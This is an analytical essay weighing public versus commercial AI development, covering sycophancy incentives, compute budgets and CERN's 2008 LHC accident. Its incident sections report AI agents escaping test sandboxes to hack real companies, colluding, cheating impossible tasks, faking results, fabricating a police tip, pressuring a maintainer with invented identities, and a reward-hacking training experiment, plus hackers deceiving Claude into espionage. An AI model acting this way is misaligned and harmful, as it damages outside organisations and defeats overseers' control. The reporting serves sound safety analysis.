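OpenAI says that it labels advertisements, keeps them separate from answers and does not let them influence what ChatGPT says (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*). It is also building controls to keep them out of sensitive or emotionally vulnerable conversations. If these controls work, OpenAI will earn nothing extra from prolonging the conversations in which flattery is most dangerous. But advertisers can now send OpenAI data on which advertisements led to purchases. This data could become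 a reward signal as easily as the thumbs-up did, though OpenAI has announced no plan to use it that way. The company is also exploring "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026), and has begun testing agents that businesses sponsor. Keeping a sponsor's interests out of an agent's answers would be harder than displaying a labelled advertisement beside them.

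Competition may restrain some of this. Anthropic mocked the advertisements in ChatGPT in its first Super Bowl campaign, presumably because it thought customers would prefer a chatbot without them.

### What a public developer could remove

Advertising can't explain the flattery of 2025, because it arrived ten months after the GPT-4o update. The thumbs-up reward can't explain all of it either. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before OpenAI added that reward, and it already sided with people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong.

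Some of the harm comes from the training method. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises earlier research on preference data that Anthropic collected from human evaluators, which found that the evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Those evaluators were not customers, so a public laboratory that trained its models on the same kind of ratings would also get some flattery.

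A developer could probably reduce flattery by choosing its raters carefully. Shapira and colleagues suspect that flattery is worst when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, because that person may already hold the mistaken view that the answer endorses. They haven't tested this. Williams and colleagues add that a model normally has no information about an independent rater, so it can't tailor its manipulation to that person's weaknesses. Independent raters would therefore prevent the targeting of vulnerable people more reliably than they would prevent general flattery. If they halved the advantage of agreement in the earlier example, from one point to half a point, training with β = 1 would still raise agreement from 20 to 29 percent. Nobody has measured how much flattery comes from the training method and how much from business incentives.

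Some companies also hire independent raters. Users' ratings appeal to companies because they are free, and they might appeal just as much to a public laboratory with a tight budget. Either kind of developer could also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, but applying it requires detecting agreement reliably, which is difficult when the agreement is only implied.

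Commercial incentives give developers further reason to choose a more agreeable model over a more honest one. A company with a growth target has to worry that the honest model will lose users, and it may overrule its own testers when its metrics look good. A public developer with no such target could accept lower ratings in exchange for accuracy. This is probably the strongest argument for public ownership that the evidence on flattery supports. The advantage would disappear if the ministry overseeing the laboratory judged it by how many citizens used the model or how satisfied they were, as ministries often judge public services. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require tests for sycophancy before release, which would reduce the commercial pressure without a change of owner.

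A state might also want models to favour the government. If officials chose the raters or wrote their instructions, training would amplify a preference for pro-government answers in the same way that it amplifies a preference for flattery. The resulting model would give everyone the same slant, whereas models that learn from users tell people on each side of a dispute that they are right. Under a state monopoly, citizens would have no other domestic frontier model to compare it with. They might also trust it more because it was not run for profit. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

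## What the 2026 incident reports show about risks that need no customers

Some risks, such as chatbots flattering people, require users, but most of the serious AI incidents that came to light in 2026 involved none. They happened while developers were testing their models, and they harmed outside organisations that had no part in the tests. For each incident, it helps to ask whether the harm came through a product, and whether a developer with nothing to sell would have been running the same model in the same way.

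### A model that OpenAI did not plan to release

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into computer systems. It ran the tests in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep the models off the internet. The models escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), an internal research prototype that was "not intended for release" did most of this. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part.

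Many of the agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 problems in the test, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the problems that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Instead of giving up, the agents looked for ways to cheat. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked,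 because they expected it to check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

Customers played no part in this. OpenAI runs such tests partly to decide which safeguards a released model needs, and a laboratory that released nothing would not have that reason. But it would still want to know what its models could do, particularly if its government worried about cyberattacks.

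Serving customers may even have made OpenAI's other systems safer. The company had left off its commercial safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full ability. It later found that, in the same test, ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A public laboratory could build similar protections, but it might see less need for them without outside users.

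### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 records of its own cybersecurity tests. It found that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The instructions stated that each model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the tests, had left the connection open.

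Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but this did not make it stop. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The third model broke into one company's application and stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic did not intend this research model for general release, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also notes.

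Anthropic at first called these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it revised that view and disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Its researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 record with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but still took offensive action, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. Sealing the test properly would have protected the outside companies without making the model less reckless.

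Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August, when its Muse model got onto the internet and hacked another company during a misconfigured test. KTVU reports that Irregular was running that test too. Google's Gemini broke into three companies using passwords it had guessed or found in public, also during a test of its cybersecurity skills. A public laboratory could easily hire the same contractor or make the same setup mistake.

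In October, Anthropic also described minor unintended actions in tests unrelated to hacking and in its in-house use of Claude, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*. One model ran commands on a university's server while trying to do a scientific analysis. Another, Claude Haiku 4.5, made up a witness account and submitted it through a police tip form for an unsolved murder. The police system treated the tip as spam, and it never reached the investigators. Anthropic judged the real-world effects to be slight, but it decided to cut internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards worked.

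In September, the research laboratory Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. It saw similarities with earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but would not confidently attribute the attempts to the company. Without knowing who ran the agents or why, we cannot tell whether a product was involved.

### A government tester has the same accident

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests frontier models and sells nothing. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cybersecurity test. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI had run one challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions.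 Mythos 5 took most of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it. The attempt failed. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic had already made the model available to some customers by June, so a launch deadline can't explain the lapse.

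AISI's rate of one run in 12 is far higher than Anthropic's original count of 6 runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access for a single demanding challenge, whereas Anthropic was searching a huge collection of tests, most of which it had probably sealed correctly. Because of this difference, the rates don't show that a public body is more careless. AISI's results still show that having no sales is not enough to prevent this kind of accident.

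Whether the attack began depended heavily on the model. Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 percent of the time, while three other models did so between 0 and 13 percent of the time. AISI did not build Mythos 5. If commercial haste had made the model prone to such attacks, a public developer with more time might have built a safer one.

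### Did haste cause the failures?

Anthropic's account of its own training gives this objection its best support. A program scores a model's work on the exercises Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning, so the model can learn to cheat if cheating earns a high score. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by spring 2026 it was producing these exercises "faster than our systems could vet them". In April it stopped changing them for about a month, and it flagged more than 10 percent of those in use for faults. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed automatic warnings. Anthropic suspects that the faults it failed to remove contributed to the break-ins.

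To see what such faults can do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to escape its sandbox and attack Anthropic's systems and those of outsiders. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, nor did several of the company's released models. The experiment supports a link between badly checked training exercises and dangerous behaviour, but the bad exercises were concentrated in the training, and another AI system simulated the results of every action.

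Anthropic's later investigation found no single root cause for Mythos 5's tendency to explain away evidence. The tendency did not grow during training, as it probably would have if the exercises had directly rewarded it. The earliest known incident happened in January, before the spring, when Anthropic says its checks were under strain. Haste in training is a plausible contributor, but nobody has shown it was the main cause.

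OpenAI cannot easily claim that it lacked warning. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, monitoring software raised an alert about another test, and the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI took the affected system offline the next day and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

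Resuming the tests within two days looks hasty. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the agents' messages or understand their significance. A shortage of time and a failure to pass on information could both have contributed. Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine whether they did because their investigation excluded OpenAI's response and the earlier incidents in training.

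Other causes had little to do with speed. Wijk and colleagues explain that impossible tasks got into the test by accident because it can be hard to tell whether a software flaw is exploitable. Developers deliberately switch off safeguards to measure the most a model can do, and AISI was also testing Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards.

Both companies had also focused their attention elsewhere. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on frontier training and the internal deployment of its models, which it considered the most dangerous work. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it hadn't been running such monitoring on those tests. Anthropic had begun a company-wide security drive in April. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most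 new product features, but it largely overlooked evaluations, especially those run by contractors. Because Anthropic was already giving up product work for security, this looks more like a misjudgement about where the danger lay than a refusal to spend money.

More time might have let someone notice the mistake, but time pressure need not come from customers. Neither OpenAI's summary of the causes nor Anthropic's July account mentions a launch date, although companies have little reason to volunteer one. The OpenAI prototype had no launch date, so any hurry over it more likely came from racing other developers, which a state might do too. A public developer might also neglect testing even without time pressure. In Konisky and Teodoro's study of water utilities, government-owned utilities missed more of their required tests than privately owned ones.

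### Incidents that nobody has reported

The organisations responsible supplied almost all of this evidence. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, who say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. They also acknowledge that they weighed the risk that harsh treatment would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

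Other incidents have probably gone undiscovered or undisclosed. The two organisations that Anthropic first reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's original search also missed the January incident, which came to light only when the company was gathering records for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious. A company that searches less thoroughly will report fewer incidents, so readers can't use the published counts to rank developers by safety.

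METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with access to the models and their training data. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR see a wide range of records and interview its staff, initially for eight weeks.

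In August, METR, a tester outside the industry, reported that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders (METR, 2026). So of two testers with no products, one had an accident and the other apparently did not. Two organisations are far too few to show how a public developer would perform, and neither trains frontier models. If a state laboratory classified its work, its accidents might also be harder to discover than a company's.

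### Harms that did need a product

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming tool, in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic was highly confident that a Chinese state-backed group was responsible. The hackers persuaded Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing, and it then carried out most of the campaign with little human help. They reached the model through a commercial service, so withholding it from the public would have closed that route. Withholding it would also protect ordinary users from flattery and bad advice, but they would lose any benefits they get from it.

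A company can withhold a model too. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its skill at finding security flaws, and later limited Mythos 5 in a similar way. In June the US government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 until the end of the month, as Kumari reports. The government could do this without owning the company. Although few customers could use Mythos 5, it still caused damage during testing.

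If Anthropic attributed the espionage campaign correctly, a government ran it. A public developer that blocked foreign hackers from its service would still answer to a government that employs hackers.

### Which risks would remain

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (wider effects on society). The table below uses these categories to judge what would happen if a non-commercial developer built frontier models and withheld them from the public.

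| Risk | Category | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | Malicious use | Remove | Criminals and foreign spies can't sign up for a service that doesn't exist. The risk returns if the developer opens access. |
| Harm to users | Malfunctions and systemic risks | Reduce | Only staff and officials use the model, and no growth target rewards holding their attention. |
| Loss of control in testing | Malfunctions | Keep | The developer still has to test dangerous abilities, often with safeguards off. |
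| Internal deployment | Malfunctions | Keep, or worsen | The developer can still use the model for research, with fewer outsiders to notice its faults. |
| Theft of weights | Malicious use | Keep | A capable model attracts thieves whether or not it is for sale. |
| Misuse by the developer or its government | Malicious use | Probably worsen | Officials control the model directly, and no independent company can refuse their requests. |

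The rating for testing has the most direct support, because AISI, which is not a commercial developer, had such an accident. The evidence for the internal deployment rating is thinner. Anthropic's security team concluded in April that the company's use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional methods of monitoring and controlling access. A public laboratory that used agents as heavily would face the same problem. A public laboratory might use them less if it felt no need to move fast, but one that wanted to beat a foreign rival could use them just as much.

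Closing a public service removes one way for outsiders to probe a model but does not protect the weights stored on the developer's computers. Anthropic considered Mythos capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. A foreign intelligence service might want a national laboratory's model even more, since stealing it could also reveal a rival state's capabilities.

The last rating depends heavily on the country. Public ownership would prevent a private company's executives from using a powerful model for their own ends. But a company can refuse a government's request, as Anthropic did when it clashed with the Defense Department, while the director of a state laboratory could be fired for refusing. Independent courts and a legislature with access to the laboratory's records might make up for some of that lost resistance. Under a state monopoly, though, there would be no other domestic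 frontier developer whose staff could tell them what such a model could do.

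## Whether product work slows the growth of capabilities

A developer that withholds its models has no customers, which frees chips and engineers for other work. If it uses them to build stronger models, it might reach dangerous capabilities sooner than a company that sells its models would, leaving less time for safety research. But customers also fund the next model, so a developer without them needs another source of money. The companies' financial accounts show roughly how large each effect is.

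### What customers use up

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's computing and spending, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and about $2 billion running its models for users. The estimate relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a forecast for the last quarter. It leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

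Anthropic's share filing allows a newer split. Tom's Hardware worked it out, adding its own estimate of the most that free access to Claude could have cost:

| | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, first half of 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on computing | about $7 billion | $2.3 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Share for users, paying and free | about 29% | at most 49% | at most 34% |
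| Share for research, training and internal use | about 71% | at least 51% | at least 66% |

Anthropic's revenue rose fourteenfold between the two periods, yet the share of computing that went to users fell. Both companies used most of their computing for research, so products use less of it than their prominence suggests.

Even these shares probably overstate what a developer would gain by giving up its customers. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing that it rented at short notice and at higher prices, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That was about half of its computing bill. Anthropic rents this way when demand exceeds the capacity it has secured, so without customers it would presumably have rented less. Training also doesn't always compete with customers for chips. Axios' *AI's compute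 wars* (2026) cites a source who says that Anthropic schedules training around the hours when customers are busiest.

The accounts don't divide staff time or managers' attention in the same way, but one decision at OpenAI suggests that both matter. Epoch AI thinks the company used less computing to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than to train GPT-4.5. A larger run would have taken longer, and market pressure probably made OpenAI unwilling to wait. The product schedule seems to have limited the model's size, but it may not have slowed research overall, since Epoch AI also puts OpenAI's spending on research computing at a projected $9 billion in 2025, up from $5 billion in 2024.

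### A gain of two and a half months

Suppose a developer uses 2 of every 7 units of computing to serve users, as OpenAI roughly did in 2024. If it ends the product and keeps all its chips, research goes from 5 units to 7, an increase of 1.4 times. Suppose also that the computing used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year, which is close to its historical rate. The time gained is then

12 × ln(1.4) / ln(5) ≈ 2.5 months

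The developer gets this gain only once. It moves two and a half months ahead on the growth curve and then grows no faster than before. Anthropic's split for the first half of 2026 gives a multiplier of at most 1.5 and a gain of about three months.

More computing could be worth more than this if AI systems do much of the research themselves. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, and that about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. A developer that moved chips from serving customers to research could run more of these agents as well as more experiments. It would also rely more heavily on internal deployment, which carries risks.

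The effect on safety depends on what the developer does with the chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate computing. Soni reports that about 6 percent of Anthropic's AI research computing went to safety in a sample week in July, though Anthropic classed work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. Combined with figures for the first half of the year, this means that safety received about 4 of every 100 units of computing, while users accounted for at most 34. If Anthropic stopped serving users and divided those 34 units as it divides its research computing now, safety would gain 2 units and other research 32. If it gave all 34 to safety, safety computing would rise more than ninefold.

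A public developer could make the second choice more easily than a company, because it would have no product that could fall behind. But a government that had set up the project to beat a rival would probably prefer the first.

### Paying for the next model

Until recently, investors paid for much of Anthropic's growth. In 2025 the company took in nearly $4.6 billion and spent $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion on computing, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). In the first half of 2026, its revenue was almost twice its computing bill. In the third quarter, it took in $17 billion and had operating expenses of $17.5 billion, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Customers were then covering nearly all of the company's costs, including research. Anthropic had spent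 very little of the $141 billion it had raised by the end of June, Mowshowitz notes in thezvi.

Those customers want new models. *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (Grandhi, 2026) reports that models less than six months old earned more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the September quarter. If the company stopped improving its models for a year, it could lose much of that income to competitors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* notes that Anthropic also told investors its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models. Selling products therefore gives a company the money and a pressing reason to build stronger models, which probably speeds up the growth of capabilities more than customers' use of computing slows it.

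A government that took over the funding would face very large bills. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates the company's computing costs at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic has committed to pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That sum, for a single developer, is more than a third of the $200 billion in research and development that Schneier and Sanders say Congress manages.

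The next table compares a public developer that has just ended its product with a company that keeps its own. The company's research computing grows fivefold a year. The public developer starts with 1.4 times as much but may grow more slowly:

| Yearly growth in the public developer's research computing | Time until the company catches up | Public developer's research computing after two years, as a share of the company's |
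|---|---|---|
| 5 times | Never | 140% |
| 4 times | 18 months | 90% |
| 3 times | 8 months | 50% |
| 2 times | 4 months | 22% |
| None | 2.5 months | 6% |

Even at threefold growth, a rate few public budgets have ever reached, the head start is gone in eight months. These figures are illustrative, and companies may not sustain fivefold growth either. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that the largest developers plan to build far more than their profits can pay for, but concludes from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to be the first thing to stop them.

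A government could also find computing in other ways, such as merging developers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and Anthropic probably had more than a million, according to Epoch AI. Together they would have had about 1.6 times what OpenAI had alone. If they also gave up their products, and OpenAI's 2024 split between research and products applied to both, the merged project would have had 2.2 times OpenAI's research computing, a gain of about six months. Google and Meta together owned roughly a third of the world's AI computing, and used much of it for purposes other than frontier AI. A state monopoly that could requisition those chips would gain far more from them than from closing ChatGPT.

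Hadshar and Davidson expect a centralised project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less innovative, and they don't know whether the extra computing would make up for it. Research depends on many small decisions about hiring, experiments and data, and a centralised project would have no domestic competitor whose results could show that it was making them badly.

Supporters of a public developer may want slow growth, since it leaves more time for safety research. But if private companies continue at full speed, a public laboratory with 6 percent of their research computing would have little influence over how anyone builds frontier models. A state monopoly would slow development across the whole country, but it would also shrink or eliminate the country's lead over foreign rivals.

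Products also bring in usage data, but its value is harder to estimate. OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings shows that more user data can make a model worse. Developers can use programs to score many coding and mathematics exercises without any users, and their own staff can supply examples of difficult work. At Anthropic, people worked with AI on more than 90 percent of research work in August. A laboratory without customers would mainly lose examples from other occupations, such as nursing or law. Its models might still become excellent at research while remaining poor at much else, so the loss would do little to delay AI that builds better AI.

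### Developers that tried to avoid products

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said they would build a single product, a safe AI far more capable than people, and sell nothing until it was finished, so that short-term commercial pressure could not affect their work. Investors valued the company at $32 billion in April 2025. Gross left for Meta that summer and Sutskever became chief executive. In November 2025, when the company had released nothing, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it had raised $3 billion.

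He argued that this money went further than it seemed, because other companies spend so much on serving users, on sales staff and on research into product features. The accounts support him only in part. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024 alone, not counting the computing needed to serve its users. Anthropic's total spending on computing now reaches $3 billion in about a month. Safe Superintelligence shows that investors will sometimes fund research with no product in sight, but the amount was small by the standards of frontier companies. The company had published no model, so outsiders couldn't tell whether working without product cycles had made its work faster or safer.

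Sutskever also told Patel that he might abandon the plan to release nothing until the work was finished, because it might take a long time and because he saw value in the world encountering powerful AI before then.

Some researchers have left OpenAI because they thought it put products first. Jerry Tworek, who had worked on its reasoning models, resigned in January 2026 to pursue research that he said was hard to do there. He was soon reported to be raising money for his own company, Core Automation. The Financial Times reported in February that other senior staff had left as OpenAI favoured ChatGPT over long-term research. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, replied that foundational research still received most of its computing power. Both accounts could be true, because a researcher can lose support for an unusual project while the total research budget grows. Jan Leike, who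 left in 2024, went to Anthropic, whose revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was well above OpenAI's.

### Learning from releases

Sutskever's second reason is an old argument for releasing models early. Altman made it for OpenAI in 2023, saying that a series of small releases lets people, companies and governments adjust to each step, while the developer finds faults it would have missed alone. Sutskever compared AI to aircraft, which became safer mainly because engineers studied crashes and fixed the causes. If a laboratory withheld every model for years, the public might face a large, sudden change if the laboratory finally released one or a thief published it.

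The GPT-4o update is good evidence for this view. Within a weekend, users noticed a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed. But releases seem to expose some faults much better than others. Customers were already using Claude Opus 4.7 when Anthropic searched its own test records and found that the model had attacked a real company. Hackers did expose a weakness in Claude Code, but they did so by using it for espionage. Aircraft engineers learned a great deal from crashes because each crash did limited damage. A developer can't count on the damage being limited when a model could help someone cause a catastrophe.

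Releases also put pressure on rivals. The Korea Times describes Anthropic's launch of Opus 5.5 in September as an attempt to counter OpenAI's momentum after GPT-6 Astra. A release can also show competitors what is possible, which saves them expensive experiments. Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to the final training of the models it released. Most of the rest went to finding out what worked, and a competitor that learns this from the leader can copy the result for a fraction of the cost.

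A developer could get some of the benefits of release without starting that reaction. It could give a model to a few hundred outside testers, as companies have done with models skilled at hacking, and publish what they find. OpenAI told the public much about the prototype that attacked Hugging Face without letting anyone use it. A small group of testers would probably miss faults that show up only in unusual conversations or among vulnerable people, but those faults matter least while the public has no access. For the most dangerous abilities, restricted testing looks better than a general release if the testers are independent and free to publish.

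## Deadlines and prestige in publicly funded physics

A public AI laboratory would have no product launches, but government deadlines and scientists' desire to be first could still rush its work. Large physics projects resemble such a laboratory in some ways, since they cost billions, employ many specialists and sell nothing. If sales were the main cause of haste, these projects would seldom have postponed tests or taken risks to meet deadlines.

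### A start-up in front of the world

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a 27-kilometre ring of magnets in a tunnel near Geneva that steers two beams of protons into each other. It belongs to CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, which 20 member countries funded in 2008. On 7 August that year, CERN (2008) announced that it would first try to circulate a beam on 10 September. "We're finishing a marathon with a sprint," said Lyn Evans, the project leader. CERN had always promised to start that summer, and Moseman (2008) noted in *The Large Hadron Collider Will Finally Start Smashing in September* that the date fell just within it.

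The physicist who gave the countdown later wrote for CERN that starting such a machine in public was "unheard of", but that the laboratory had little choice. Newspapers were widely repeating a rumour that the LHC would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, and reporters would come whether or not CERN invited them. More than 300 media outlets came, and an estimated billion people watched.

The LHC was not yet ready for high energies. Bending more energetic protons takes stronger magnetic fields, which need more electric current. In seven of the ring's eight sectors, engineers had already tested the main magnets at 9,300 amperes, enough for beams with an energy of 5.5 trillion electronvolts (TeV). In sector 3-4 they had gone only to 7,000 amperes before the first beam, according to slides from CERN. ATLAS e-News' *Update on the LHC* (2008) says that CERN had commissioned the sector to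 just 1 TeV, although 7,000 amperes would support about 4 TeV. CERN therefore held its public event before finishing its tests, but either level was more than enough for the first beam, which had an energy of 0.45 TeV.

The team got the beam around the ring in just under an hour. A transformer then failed and cut off the cooling in two sectors, and the team used the wait to finish testing sector 3-4. On 19 September, during what CERN's Bordry (2011) described as the last test of the last circuit of the last sector, a joint between two magnets failed at 8,700 amperes.

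The cable in these magnets loses all electrical resistance when liquid helium cools it to 1.9 degrees above absolute zero, but a bad joint keeps some resistance and gives off heat. CERN (2008) reported that the voltage across the faulty section reached 1 volt in less than a second, at about 9,000 amperes. This produced about 9 kilowatts of heat where there should be almost none. An electric arc burned through the helium vessel, and the helium expanded into the vacuum jacket around the magnets faster than the relief valves could let it out. The pressure tore some magnets from their anchors in the concrete floor.

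In October 2008, CERN expected to repair at most 29 magnets. By December it had decided to remove 53, according to CERN's *Follow up of the incident of 19 September 2008 at the LHC* (2008). Soot from the arc had got into their beam pipes, and chips of insulation had travelled much further. R&D World reported that CERN expected the repairs and additional safety systems to cost about 40 million Swiss francs. CERN did not circulate another beam until late November 2009.

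### What CERN's investigators found

CERN set up a task force of specialists within days. The arc had destroyed the joint, so CERN said its exact defect "will always remain speculative", but engineers produced similar defects in the laboratory by badly violating the assembly procedure. The designers had also sized the relief valves for a smaller leak. Evans told physicists that for an hour before the failure, a valve in that part of the cooling system had kept opening to let in more cold helium. The team recognised this as a warning only afterwards.

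CERN then developed more sensitive ways to find bad joints, and found another two suspect ones inside magnets that manufacturers had supplied. It planned to install about 2,000 electronic units to detect abnormal resistance, and to make the openings through which helium could escape 40 times as large.

The public date probably did not cause the accident. The first beam needed very little current, and the joint would presumably have failed whenever engineers raised the current far enough. If CERN had finished its tests before inviting the press, it would probably have broken the same magnets a few weeks earlier. Haste might have mattered more when crews were making the joints. In 2004 a newly installed helium line failed, and CERN had to rearrange the whole installation schedule to replace it. The ring needed 65,000 electrical connections between superconducting cables, according to CERN Courier's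 *Incident in sector 3-4 of the LHC* (2008). A crew that was behind schedule could easily have made a bad connection or failed to notice one.

Nobody has established that this happened. According to *The Sector 3-4 Incident* (Lebrun, 2009), the task force's mandate covered design assumptions, manufacturing, test data and risk analyses. It did not mention the schedule. The American physicist Michio Kaku said the cause was probably human error "caused by rushing the project", but he was an outsider and offered no evidence.

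People at CERN disagreed publicly about who was at fault for the accident. Robert Aymar, the director general, called it "unforeseen". Lucio Rossi, who had overseen production of the superconducting magnets, argued in a journal that CERN could have avoided it. "Any technical fault is a human fault," he said, as reported in Physics Today's *Did design flaws doom the LHC?* (2010).

CERN has no shareholders, but it still described the accident favourably. Its October statement said that the safety systems had performed as expected, and then described relief valves that could not hold the pressure down. In January 2009, however, the director general asked a second task force to study the danger to people in the tunnels (Delille, Evrard and colleagues, 2009, *Task Force Report, Safety of Personnel in LHC underground areas following the*), and an external committee reviewed its work.

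### Half energy, with a rival still searching

CERN was more cautious when it restarted the LHC. Each joint has a copper sheath that should briefly carry the current if the superconductor fails. Tests after the accident showed that some of this copper was too poor for the full design energy of 7 TeV per beam. Engineers would have to shut the machine for about a year to fix it. Steve Myers, the director of accelerators, told The Independent that he wouldn't call this a design flaw (*Hadron Collider to be closed amid fears of a very big bang*).

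Aymar's successor, Rolf Heuer, chose to restart at 3.5 TeV, half the design energy. In a statement reproduced in *LHC restart at 3.5 TeV*, he said this would let the operators gain experience running the machine safely while opening new territory for the experiments. He expected to raise the energy later in the same run. By early 2010 the plan had changed, and Johnston (2010) reported in *'Subtle defect' worry at LHC* that full energy would have to wait until 2013. CERN went only to 4 TeV before it shut down the machine to repair the joints.

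CERN ran the LHC at lower energy while Fermilab, an American government laboratory near Chicago, was also looking for the Higgs boson, a particle that theory predicted but nobody had seen. Fermilab's collider ran until September 2011. Running at lower energy meant the LHC would produce fewer Higgs bosons and need longer to find one, but CERN still announced the discovery in July 2012.

This is good evidence that a public laboratory can hold back for years even with a great discovery at stake, but the choice was easier than it looks. Even at 3.5 TeV, the LHC's beams had more than three times the energy of Fermilab's, and a second accident would almost certainly have delayed CERN more than running at lower energy did. The rivals were also friendly. When a set of LHC magnets failed a pressure test in 2007, Fermilab staff helped design the solution. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race,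 a team takes fewer risks when it minds a rival's success less. Physicists at the two laboratories probably minded much less than two governments competing over AI would.

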